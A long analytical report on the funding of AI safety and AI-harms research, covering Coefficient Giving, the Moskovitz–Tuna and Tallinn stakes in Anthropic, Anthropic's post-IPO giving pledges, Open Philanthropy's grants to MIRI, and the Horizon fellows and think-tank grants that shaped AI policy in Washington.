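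Groups that study the harms AI is already causing get most of their money from older, more general foundations. In November 2023 ten of these foundations, including the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In October 2025 MacArthur and Omidyar led another coalition of ten, called Humanity AI, which promised $500 million over five years. These sums cover education, the arts and employment as well as research on discrimination, so only part will reach groups that criticise AI companies. Ford, MacArthur and others had earlier given $3.7 million to start the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after Google forced her out.

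Ford's money came from cars, MacArthur's from insurance, and Pierre Omidyar's from the auction site eBay, which he founded. Their endowments presumably include technology shares, as most large endowments do, but their income does not depend on the success of one AI developer. Their priorities also affect whom they fund, since a foundation that cares about racial justice will tend to pick researchers who look for racial bias.

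Governments have mostly funded their own institutes. The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests models itself. Berger thinks government institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that donors should build up expertise from which regulators can later recruit, though as a grantmaker he has an interest in that argument.

Public programmes also use private money. The National Science Foundation's $10.9 million programme on AI safety was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Anthropic and Amazon were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund that the British institute launched in 2025. A researcher with a government grant may therefore also be spending a donor's or a company's money.

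### One grantmaker's share of the field

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient has supplied 30 to 40% of "all tracked funding from any source" for AI safety research, or about $336 million since 2017. The essay does not list the other funders, define "tracked" or give an end date. It later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011, which contradicts Smith's figure of $7 billion. It also describes a pledge of $37.8 billion as roughly seven times the $336 million, when the pledge is more than a hundred times that amount. These omissions and errors make the estimate a rough guide at best.

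Coefficient's share of the total depends a good deal on the figure used for its giving. If $336 million is 30 to 40% of the total, the other funders together gave between $504 million and $784 million. Using the Chronicle's figure of $580 million for Coefficient, and keeping the other funders' total the same, raises Coefficient's share to between 43% and 54%. The figures for the other funders may also be too low, in which case Coefficient's share would be smaller.

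Coefficient's share depends just as much on how the field is defined. Both sums cover philanthropy for work on catastrophic risk and related safety research. Adding the Humanity AI foundations would lower the share, and adding what AI companies spend on their own safety teams would probably lower it much further. But the companies' staff are not independent critics of their employers, so the narrower count is better for assessing outside scrutiny.

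In an October 2025 post, Coefficient acknowledged having "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, quotes the post in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* and discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their shares to a non-profit. According to KSL, a spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they did so to avoid profiting personally. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) values the stake at $500 million and says the non-profit will reinvest the returns.

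The couple have not named the non-profit, and accounts differ on where the shares are held. Moskovitz has said they are "entirely in our foundation". Berger wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. Both statements could be true, because Good Ventures and Coefficient are separate bodies and the couple may have other foundations. Protos found no mention of Anthropic in Good Ventures' tax filing, but the filing groups private investments under general headings and may cover a year before the transfer. The non-profit's public tax returns will name the couple only if it is a private foundation.

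If Anthropic's success raises the value of the non-profit's shares in the company, the non-profit could sell some of them and give the proceeds to causes that the couple choose, which could include AI risk groups. Nobody has shown that it has given away proceeds from such a sale.

Anthropic's growth could also benefit AI groups indirectly. Suppose the non-profit took over $200 million a year of malaria grants that Good Ventures used to pay. Good Ventures would then have $200 million more a year for AI groups, even though no Anthropic shares had funded them. Berger's statement about where the shares went therefore doesn't rule out an indirect benefit.

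How much this matters depends on the size of the stake, which the published estimates leave very uncertain. At $500 million, it would equal about 5% of Good Ventures' assets. Protos cites a later Forbes estimate of up to 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would have been worth nearly $9 billion when Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a value of about $1.1 trillion, almost as much as all the assets in Good Ventures' last filing. With a stake that size, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the non-profit about $900 million.

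The writer Kevin Bass made the harshest version of the charge in September 2026. He claimed that Anthropic shares fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which pay for alarming journalism and for the organisation that tests Anthropic's models, and that the alarm raises the value of the shares. Protos reported the claim without checking it. The couple did own the stake, and Coefficient does fund journalism about AI. But Bass's argument also depends on proceeds from the shares having reached those groups and on warnings of disaster making Anthropic more valuable, and the evidence for both is weak. Fear of AI might help a company with a reputation for caution, but it might equally lead to laws that slow the company down.

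Moskovitz's defence is that there is "no personal benefit". A completed gift to a charity removes the couple's profit, which is more than most investors in AI companies have done, though they may have received a tax deduction, depending on the vehicle's legal form. They presumably still have a say in how the non-profit spends its money, and its budget still grows with Anthropic. In the terms used for the Larkfield Institute, the couple have greatly reduced a personal conflict of interest, but groups that rely on their grants may still depend financially on the company's success.

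### Tallinn's investments

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as an observer on the company's board. He has said he invests partly to argue for caution from the inside. Because his holdings are private, outsiders can't work out how much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Anthropic.

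He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that scores AI companies on how they manage risk, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic has consistently come first in SaferAI's ratings. But SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score in stages from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, so the ratings are not simply a favour to an investor. Anthropic's first place could reflect real differences between the companies or a method that suits Anthropic. SaferAI publishes its method, so critics can check it for bias, but it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest.

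### Holden Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, joining when OpenAI received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others in 2021. Dario is its chief executive, and Daniela, who is now married to Karnofsky, is its president. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, and according to Transformer he led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models.

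Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. For several years, he helped decide which AI policy groups received money while also having a duty to an AI company.

Karnofsky no longer works at Coefficient, and he and the grantmaker have been open about his marriage and his job. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his position at Anthropic had influenced a grant, but argues that nothing would prevent such influence. Some of his former colleagues still choose grantees, and they could favour Anthropic's view of AI without hearing from him, because they shared much of it before the company existed. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes of others in the field.

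Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, so the claim that the donors gain nothing does not apply to their household. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the pledged portion is worth about $112 billion at the listing price. If the founders hold equal stakes, each would give away about $16 billion, and Amodei would keep about $4 billion.

In a post that Transformer quotes, Karnofsky also observed that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might review the company. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and a reviewer that relied on donated Anthropic shares would struggle to meet that condition.

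### The pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, with an offer price of $83. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the company and its people have promised to give away.

| Promise | Estimated value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving |
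| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at $95 a share | Most staff cannot sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Shares the company adds to employees' gifts | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding; sales restricted for up to a year |

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it made the fund an ordinary limited company rather than a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. The board may add another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half. Anthropic says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political gifts. But Anthropic still controls the shares it transferred, and any group that takes the fund's money will be taking it from Anthropic.

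The money from Anthropic's employees is different, because each of them can pick the recipients. About half of the 5,300 staff take part in the company's giving programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. Many will probably give to causes unconnected with AI, such as malaria nets. A small part of the workforce has promised at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, an effective altruist pledge. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish article, cites a *Financial Times* count of more than 60 current and former employees who have done so.

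In its stock-market filing, Anthropic called the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Two scholars who follow such donors told Transformer that they expect the staff or founders to keep their word, while the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, warned that people's values change once they are rich. The pledges began only this year, so they have no track record yet.

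Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argues that the coming gifts from Anthropic employees would be safer for recipients than FTX's were. Anthropic has real products and revenue, and its employees earned their shares honestly, so no court would make recipients return the gifts even if the company later failed. A fall in the share price would still shrink gifts that donors had promised but not yet made.

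### Berger's projection of $40 billion a year

Berger told Smith in September 2026 that AI fortunes could add "$40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy, the equivalent of four or five Gates Foundations. He was using a May estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this is a projection and that nobody has committed to giving the money.

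Only one of the two listings has happened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had postponed its listing and cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Its charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about a quarter of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025, so the lower valuation would reduce the foundation's wealth.

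The Anthropic promises alone come to about $248 billion at the offer price, if none of them overlap. A tenth of that each year would be roughly $25 billion, but giving at that rate cannot start yet. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, or until mid-May 2027 at the latest. The founders, and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company, must wait up to a year. If Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit holds close to the 0.8% Forbes estimates, the longer wait applies to it too. Some shares can be sold sooner, including up to a tenth of ordinary employees' holdings from the first day.

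Ransohoff's projection also depends on how fast the money is spent. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds, which many of Anthropic's staff use, have no minimum. At 5%, her $370 billion would provide $18.5 billion a year, half of what she projected. The price may not hold either. It reached $111.50 in the first trades but had fallen below $83 by 24 November.

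If 5% of $40 billion a year went to the AI groups, they would receive $2 billion, more than three times what the Chronicle says Open Philanthropy had given to build the field over its whole history. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, because the donors from Anthropic are many separate individuals, but he does not expect Coefficient to dominate.

Thousands of new donors would make the field less concentrated by the usual measure, but nearly all of them would be giving Anthropic shares, so a bad year for the company would cut most of their gifts at once. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. That overstates the dependence so far, because most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook. It would fairly describe a group that relied on donations from Anthropic's staff, however many of them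 gave.

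## How AI grantmakers choose, and what they leave unfunded

Coefficient Giving and its main donors strongly influence which groups working on catastrophic AI risk can hire and grow. They have explained their choices most fully for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI's dealings with them run from a refusal of funding in 2012 to a $10 million gift in 2026, and both sides have published their arguments.

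### The 2012 critique

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Its staff expected that someone would eventually build a machine far more intelligent than any person. They thought it would wipe out humanity unless its goals closely matched human values, and they wanted to work out how to specify such goals before it was built.

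Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. In June 2010, Holden Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider it a strong opportunity for a donor. He gave his full reasons two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Even if the institute built its AI and a hundred of the best-qualified people checked the AI's goals, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first.

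He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. A very intelligent program might likewise be a "tool" that reports its calculations instead of an "agent" that acts on them. It could then help people solve the safety problem. He also saw a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant.

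Other complaints concerned the organisation. It had few endorsements from experts and published little, and its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, though they had achieved little to support this. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised anyone who accepted his arguments not to donate, and suggested saving the money in a donor-advised fund for other work on threats to human survival.

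Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he described fixes such as having several people check the bank accounts. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation, but he still disagreed with the tool argument. He thought getting the mathematics of a "tool" right would be almost as hard as getting an "agent" right.

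According to LessWrong's page *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the institute's supporters gathered. Members upvoted an essay advising donors not to fund their community's leading institute, although critics often describe the community as closed to dissent.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the danger seriously. His longer account is in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they must have good arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested or afraid of seeming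 unserious.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom then published *Superintelligence* (2014), which made much the same case as the institute, but more carefully. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or mock it, but Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky also saw no AI researcher use his tool argument against the book. New methods of training AI made him doubt that engineers could easily build powerful tools whose reasoning people could inspect. The institute, by then called MIRI, had improved its management too.

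Karnofsky concluded that a lack of expert support was weaker evidence against an idea than he had thought, and that he should give more weight to arguments effective altruists took seriously. That was reasonable in a field with no recognised experts, but a grantmaker that listens more to the movement it funds is less likely to notice when the movement is wrong.

### The 2016 review and the larger grants

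The same day, MIRI announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, which published a long account of its doubts. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four of its technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) read four of them, two advisers to each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result, "logical induction", was an unpublished method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Only Christiano and a staff member assessed it, because MIRI wanted it kept confidential.

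The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, with one clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but it had several reasons to give something. It was unsure of its verdict, and MIRI was unlikely to get money from traditional funders. MIRI had also described the problem of matching an AI's goals to human values long before most people, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. MIRI also seemed "particularly well-aligned with our values". Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from nothing to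 $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude.

Few grantmakers publish the case against their own grants in such detail. Open Philanthropy released anonymous reviews of three papers, and it preferred work by newer staff partly because Christiano might have collaborated on the older work. But the four advisers had a stake in the subject. They had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out an approach closer to ordinary AI research, and Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work of that kind.

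MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and that most of the criticisms were reasonable. It had predicted, without much confidence, that reviewers would be unimpressed. It still thought two of the criticised papers were more important than the reviewers did, because those papers had led directly to logical induction.

That argument won support the next year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains that a highly regarded AI researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The advisers remained sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now thought it much clearer that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had already funded several other groups.

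| Year | Grant to MIRI | Approximate share of MIRI's budget | Main reason given for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | A quarter | To signal qualified support |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Half | One very positive outside review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Not given | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | 60%, with part of the 2019 grant | Combined judgments of a committee |

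Open Philanthropy said when it announced the 2019 grant that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that its Committee for Effective Altruism Support had set the amount. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the same explanation for 2020. MIRI (2020) put the funding at $4.38 million a year, almost nine times the 2016 figure, although Open Philanthropy's stated view of the research had hardly changed since 2017. A committee set up to support effective altruism probably gave weight to MIRI's place in the movement, so its judgment can't count as independent confirmation of the research.

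MIRI (2025) says that technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and that it has since turned to warning the public about the race to build superintelligent AI. This fits the sceptical advisers' view, because the field did advance through deep learning and MIRI moved away from the work they had doubted. But Open Philanthropy had also expected MIRI to do good in ways that were hard to predict, and people who value the warnings may say that it has.

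MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million in its winter appeal and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz therefore supplied about 61% of the total, close to Open Philanthropy's share in 2020.

Moskovitz's gift counts against the theory that he funds AI groups to raise the value of his Anthropic shares. Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, and Anthropic is one of the companies trying to build very powerful AI. The funder also doesn't seem to have pressured MIRI to change its opinions, since the funder came round to MIRI's view of the danger.

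### The culture around the grants

MIRI's grants depended heavily on reputation and existing personal connections. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, a group with links to Princeton University, studied the wider community in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, April 2024).

Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting and research reinforce each other. A newcomer might read the forums, take career advice from people who write there, win an essay prize judged by people from the same circle, and then get a fellowship or a job at a group with the same funder. Even without being told what to think, the newcomer would meet the same assumptions about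 which dangers matter at each step.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls the study an ethnography. According to the paper, the study found close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust, and a small group with an outsized influence on policy, all of which could lead people to think alike. The paper itself recommends requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

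These findings describe how agreement could spread, but they don't measure how much agreement exists. The study covers one community and has no comparison group, and many young fields rely on personal contacts and private vocabulary. It also doesn't show what part money played, since people who fear the same disaster would seek each other out without a grant. But grantmakers pay for many of the prizes and fellowships, so they can strengthen existing tendencies.

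### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Some researchers who study AI's present harms say that money for catastrophic risk crowds out their work. There is little evidence for this if they mean that the same dollars would otherwise have gone to them. Moskovitz and Tuna's other large causes are global health and farm animals, so without an AI programme the money would more likely have gone there. Meanwhile, the older foundations that fund work on present harms have increased their pledges.

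The complaint is stronger when it concerns people. A graduate student who could study either subject will notice which one offers fellowships, prizes and a clear path to a job, and may never apply to a group that works on discrimination. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered whether funding MIRI would draw researchers away from leading AI laboratories and guessed that it generally would not. It did not discuss in its published reasons whether the grant might draw people away from work on present harms.

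Critics add that the money rewards people who share the funder's outlook. One exception is the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom an Open Philanthropy newsletter names as a grantee. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which attacks inflated claims about what AI can do, and the newsletter promotes his published discussion with Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy adviser, on how fast AI is developing. His grant shows that a sceptic can get money from this funder, but not how many others have tried and failed.

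### Topics the main donors closed

Some exclusions are explicit. In 2024 Good Ventures said it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and would not by default expand into new ones soon. The announcement did not list the sub-causes being dropped. One participant in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and "digital minds" (the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally).

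Moskovitz answered questions there himself, saying that each topic used up his time, energy and reputation as well as money, and that he found this harder to bear when he lacked conviction. He thought work on digital minds encouraged people to imagine that AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew part of that comment because he felt readers had misunderstood it. He hoped other donors would take over the closed topics.

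Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, was the sharpest critic. He argued that a community that tries to control AI systems without asking whether they have moral value has gone wrong. He also said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building grant programmes meant to bring in other donors, and had cut Lightcone's funding for everything except LessWrong. Another participant pointed out that Jaan Tallinn was already paying for those programmes. Habryka lost funding through these decisions, so he has direct knowledge of them but also a grievance.

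Moskovitz accepted part of the charge. He deferred to Habryka's knowledge of the community and wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. He also accepted much of the responsibility for the time lost in finding other donors. Defenders replied that few others would pay for this work. One said that Moskovitz gave more than anyone else to the causes the defender cared about most.

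A donor is entitled to stop funding a subject, but one couple supplies so much of this field's money that their doubts about a topic can leave it with hardly any support. Applicants need to know early enough to look elsewhere, and a published list of closed topics would have told them.

### Criticising the funder or Anthropic

In a LessWrong comment, Habryka made a broader accusation that he called partly speculative. He said that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center", and that people who might say something controversial got less and less money without ever hearing why. He named MIRI among the groups that could not get Open Philanthropy funding. He thought grantees could by then criticise OpenAI freely, but that telling Anthropic it should stop what it was doing was slightly risky, and that mixing praise with criticism was safer.

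Another participant, who was more tolerant of political caution than Habryka, said that Open Philanthropy had tried to block several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers because it thought the messengers were too inexperienced. The same person credited it with building the field and starting people's careers in policy, and thought the blocking had become less severe. Both accounts come from people close to the disputes, and neither included documents that outsiders could check.

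Muehlhauser, by then a grantmaker himself, replied to complaints of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum around the time of the 2024 American election. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but said the limits were much narrower than critics claimed. He said his team sent such proposals to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but lacked good proposals to fund.

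He also disputed Habryka's estimate that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Coefficient's own figure for other donors' money in 2025 supports him, though it is for a later year and covers all causes.

To show that grantees could speak freely, Muehlhauser posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. Habryka questioned some of them, and Muehlhauser agreed that two were mistakes because Open Philanthropy had never funded the journalists. The remaining examples are still evidence against a general ban on such criticism, but weaker evidence about self-censorship, because criticism that people withhold leaves no examples.

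Muehlhauser's opinions don't suggest a funder that wants only reassuring messages. In 2025 he wrote that he had believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone could be, and he encouraged people who shared Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly. But he thought most practical progress came from people working behind the scenes for years, and a grantmaker who believes that will tend to prefer quiet groups to campaigners.

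### Good work or agreement

Both motives are visible in MIRI's case. Reviewers' doubts kept the first grant small, but later grants grew much faster than Open Philanthropy's confidence in the research. Still, Open Philanthropy and MIRI agreed mainly that the danger was serious, and disagreed about how to reduce it. A funder could choose groups that agree the danger is serious and also support real argument about how to reduce it.

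A fairer test would need many decisions. Suppose 200 groups apply, half of which share the funder's outlook. Reviewers with mixed opinions score the proposals without seeing who wrote them, and rate 40 from each half as strong. If the funder supports 32 of the strong proposals from groups that share its outlook and 30 from the others, it is choosing mostly on quality. If it supports 32 and 12, agreement is strongly affecting its choices. The reviewers would have to come from outside the funder's circle, or their scores would reflect the same preference.

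Researchers could test whether grantees have reason to fear criticising Anthropic or Coefficient by comparing grant renewals for public critics with renewals for similar groups that did not criticise them. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum suggested a related test in 2026. If money from Anthropic's staff distorts the field, funding for groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than funding for other groups over five years. Groups that recommend limits might grow slowly for other reasons, such as poor management, so the comparison would also need some measure of quality.

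Neither test would detect people who never applied. Muehlhauser could explain Open Philanthropy's small number of right-of-centre grants by a shortage of good proposals, while Habryka could say that potential applicants had learned not to apply. Muehlhauser invited anyone with a promising project to answer his team's public call for proposals. If a call clearly listed the political positions its donors would accept, and many strong applications followed, that would support Habryka's explanation.

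## Philanthropic money in government and the press

Besides research, Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn have paid for advisers in Congress, a group that drafts bills, and reporters in newsrooms. Conservative outlets and newsletters have made many of the accusations about this money. The most reliable facts are those that the organisations have confirmed or that appear in public grant records.

### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

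Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in policy jobs. Politico wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022, when it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

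Several Horizon fellows worked for people involved in writing AI law. The three senators leading AI work for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two committees central to AI rules.

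The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows who work in government, and fellowships older than Horizon's work in much the same way. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, with scientific societies paying for many of them. Those societies also have interests in Washington, such as research budgets, but they are many and varied, while a single grantmaker with firm views on AI paid for Horizon's first group.

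Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. That was an overstatement, because the money came from a foundation, though its main donors held Anthropic shares. David Skaggs, former board chairman of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the fellows came from, and he called for full disclosure. Horizon published fellows' placements on its website, but someone meeting a Senate aide would have had to know to look there.

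Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows.

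A programme document from August 2022 complicates the denials about screening. It said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's "interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. People can be interested in a danger without holding a fixed opinion about it, but few who think a danger is imaginary want a career working on it. The programme therefore probably attracted people who believed in these dangers, without testing anyone's beliefs.

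The congressional offices said their own staff supervised the fellows and senators made the decisions. Senator Todd Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Politico showed that the fellows had access to people writing AI bills, but did not trace any provision of a bill to a fellow.

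### Grants to RAND and Georgetown

Politico also listed grants to think tanks that Congress relies on for technical advice. The largest went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

| Recipient | Date | Open Philanthropy grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Starting the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
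| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy for almost all its money. A CSET spokeswoman said that the centre kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stressed AI's present harms. Both statements could be true even if CSET would have to close or shrink drastically without Open Philanthropy's funding.

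RAND, a much older think tank, gets most of its income from government contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so it could have survived without the grants. The concern there was about its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's founding director and could spend both grants at his discretion. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. He also advised Congress to license advanced AI. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". He left the trust that December to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic.

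In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant, a RAND scientist named Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and that it was "not a RAND report", and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal was not final and that the organization's funding did not affect its recommendations. Alstott and Matheny were both prominent in effective altruism, so Open Philanthropy more likely chose people who already agreed with it than changed their minds. But outsiders did not know about the proposal, so they could not take the funding behind it into account.

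### Whether licensing would have helped the leading companies

Politico's most serious claim was that the network's proposals would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said a licensing regime would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Levine replied that the rules would burden only firms building the most powerful models, giving smaller developers an advantage.

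Each argument is right about a different group of companies. Suppose only developers of very large models needed a licence, and it cost $5 million a year to obtain and keep. A start-up building small models would pay nothing. Among companies building very large models, one with $1 billion in revenue would pay 0.5% of it, while one with $20 million would pay 25%. Licensing could therefore spare the smallest firms and still protect the leaders from smaller challengers.

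OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear to have a common plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also worried that catastrophic risks would draw attention away from present harms. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might legislate on AI only once, and that the network would make sure the law addressed the wrong dangers. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of harm at the same time. Civil rights groups critical of present AI systems held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September, but Raji said the other side had more money and was better coordinated.

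### What happened after 2023

Support for licensing weakened within months. A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, reported that IBM and its allies had persuaded more legislators to doubt the dangers of advanced models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, called licences for such models "the wrong path" in April 2024. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, said he would need to know the specific threat before he legislated.

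In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

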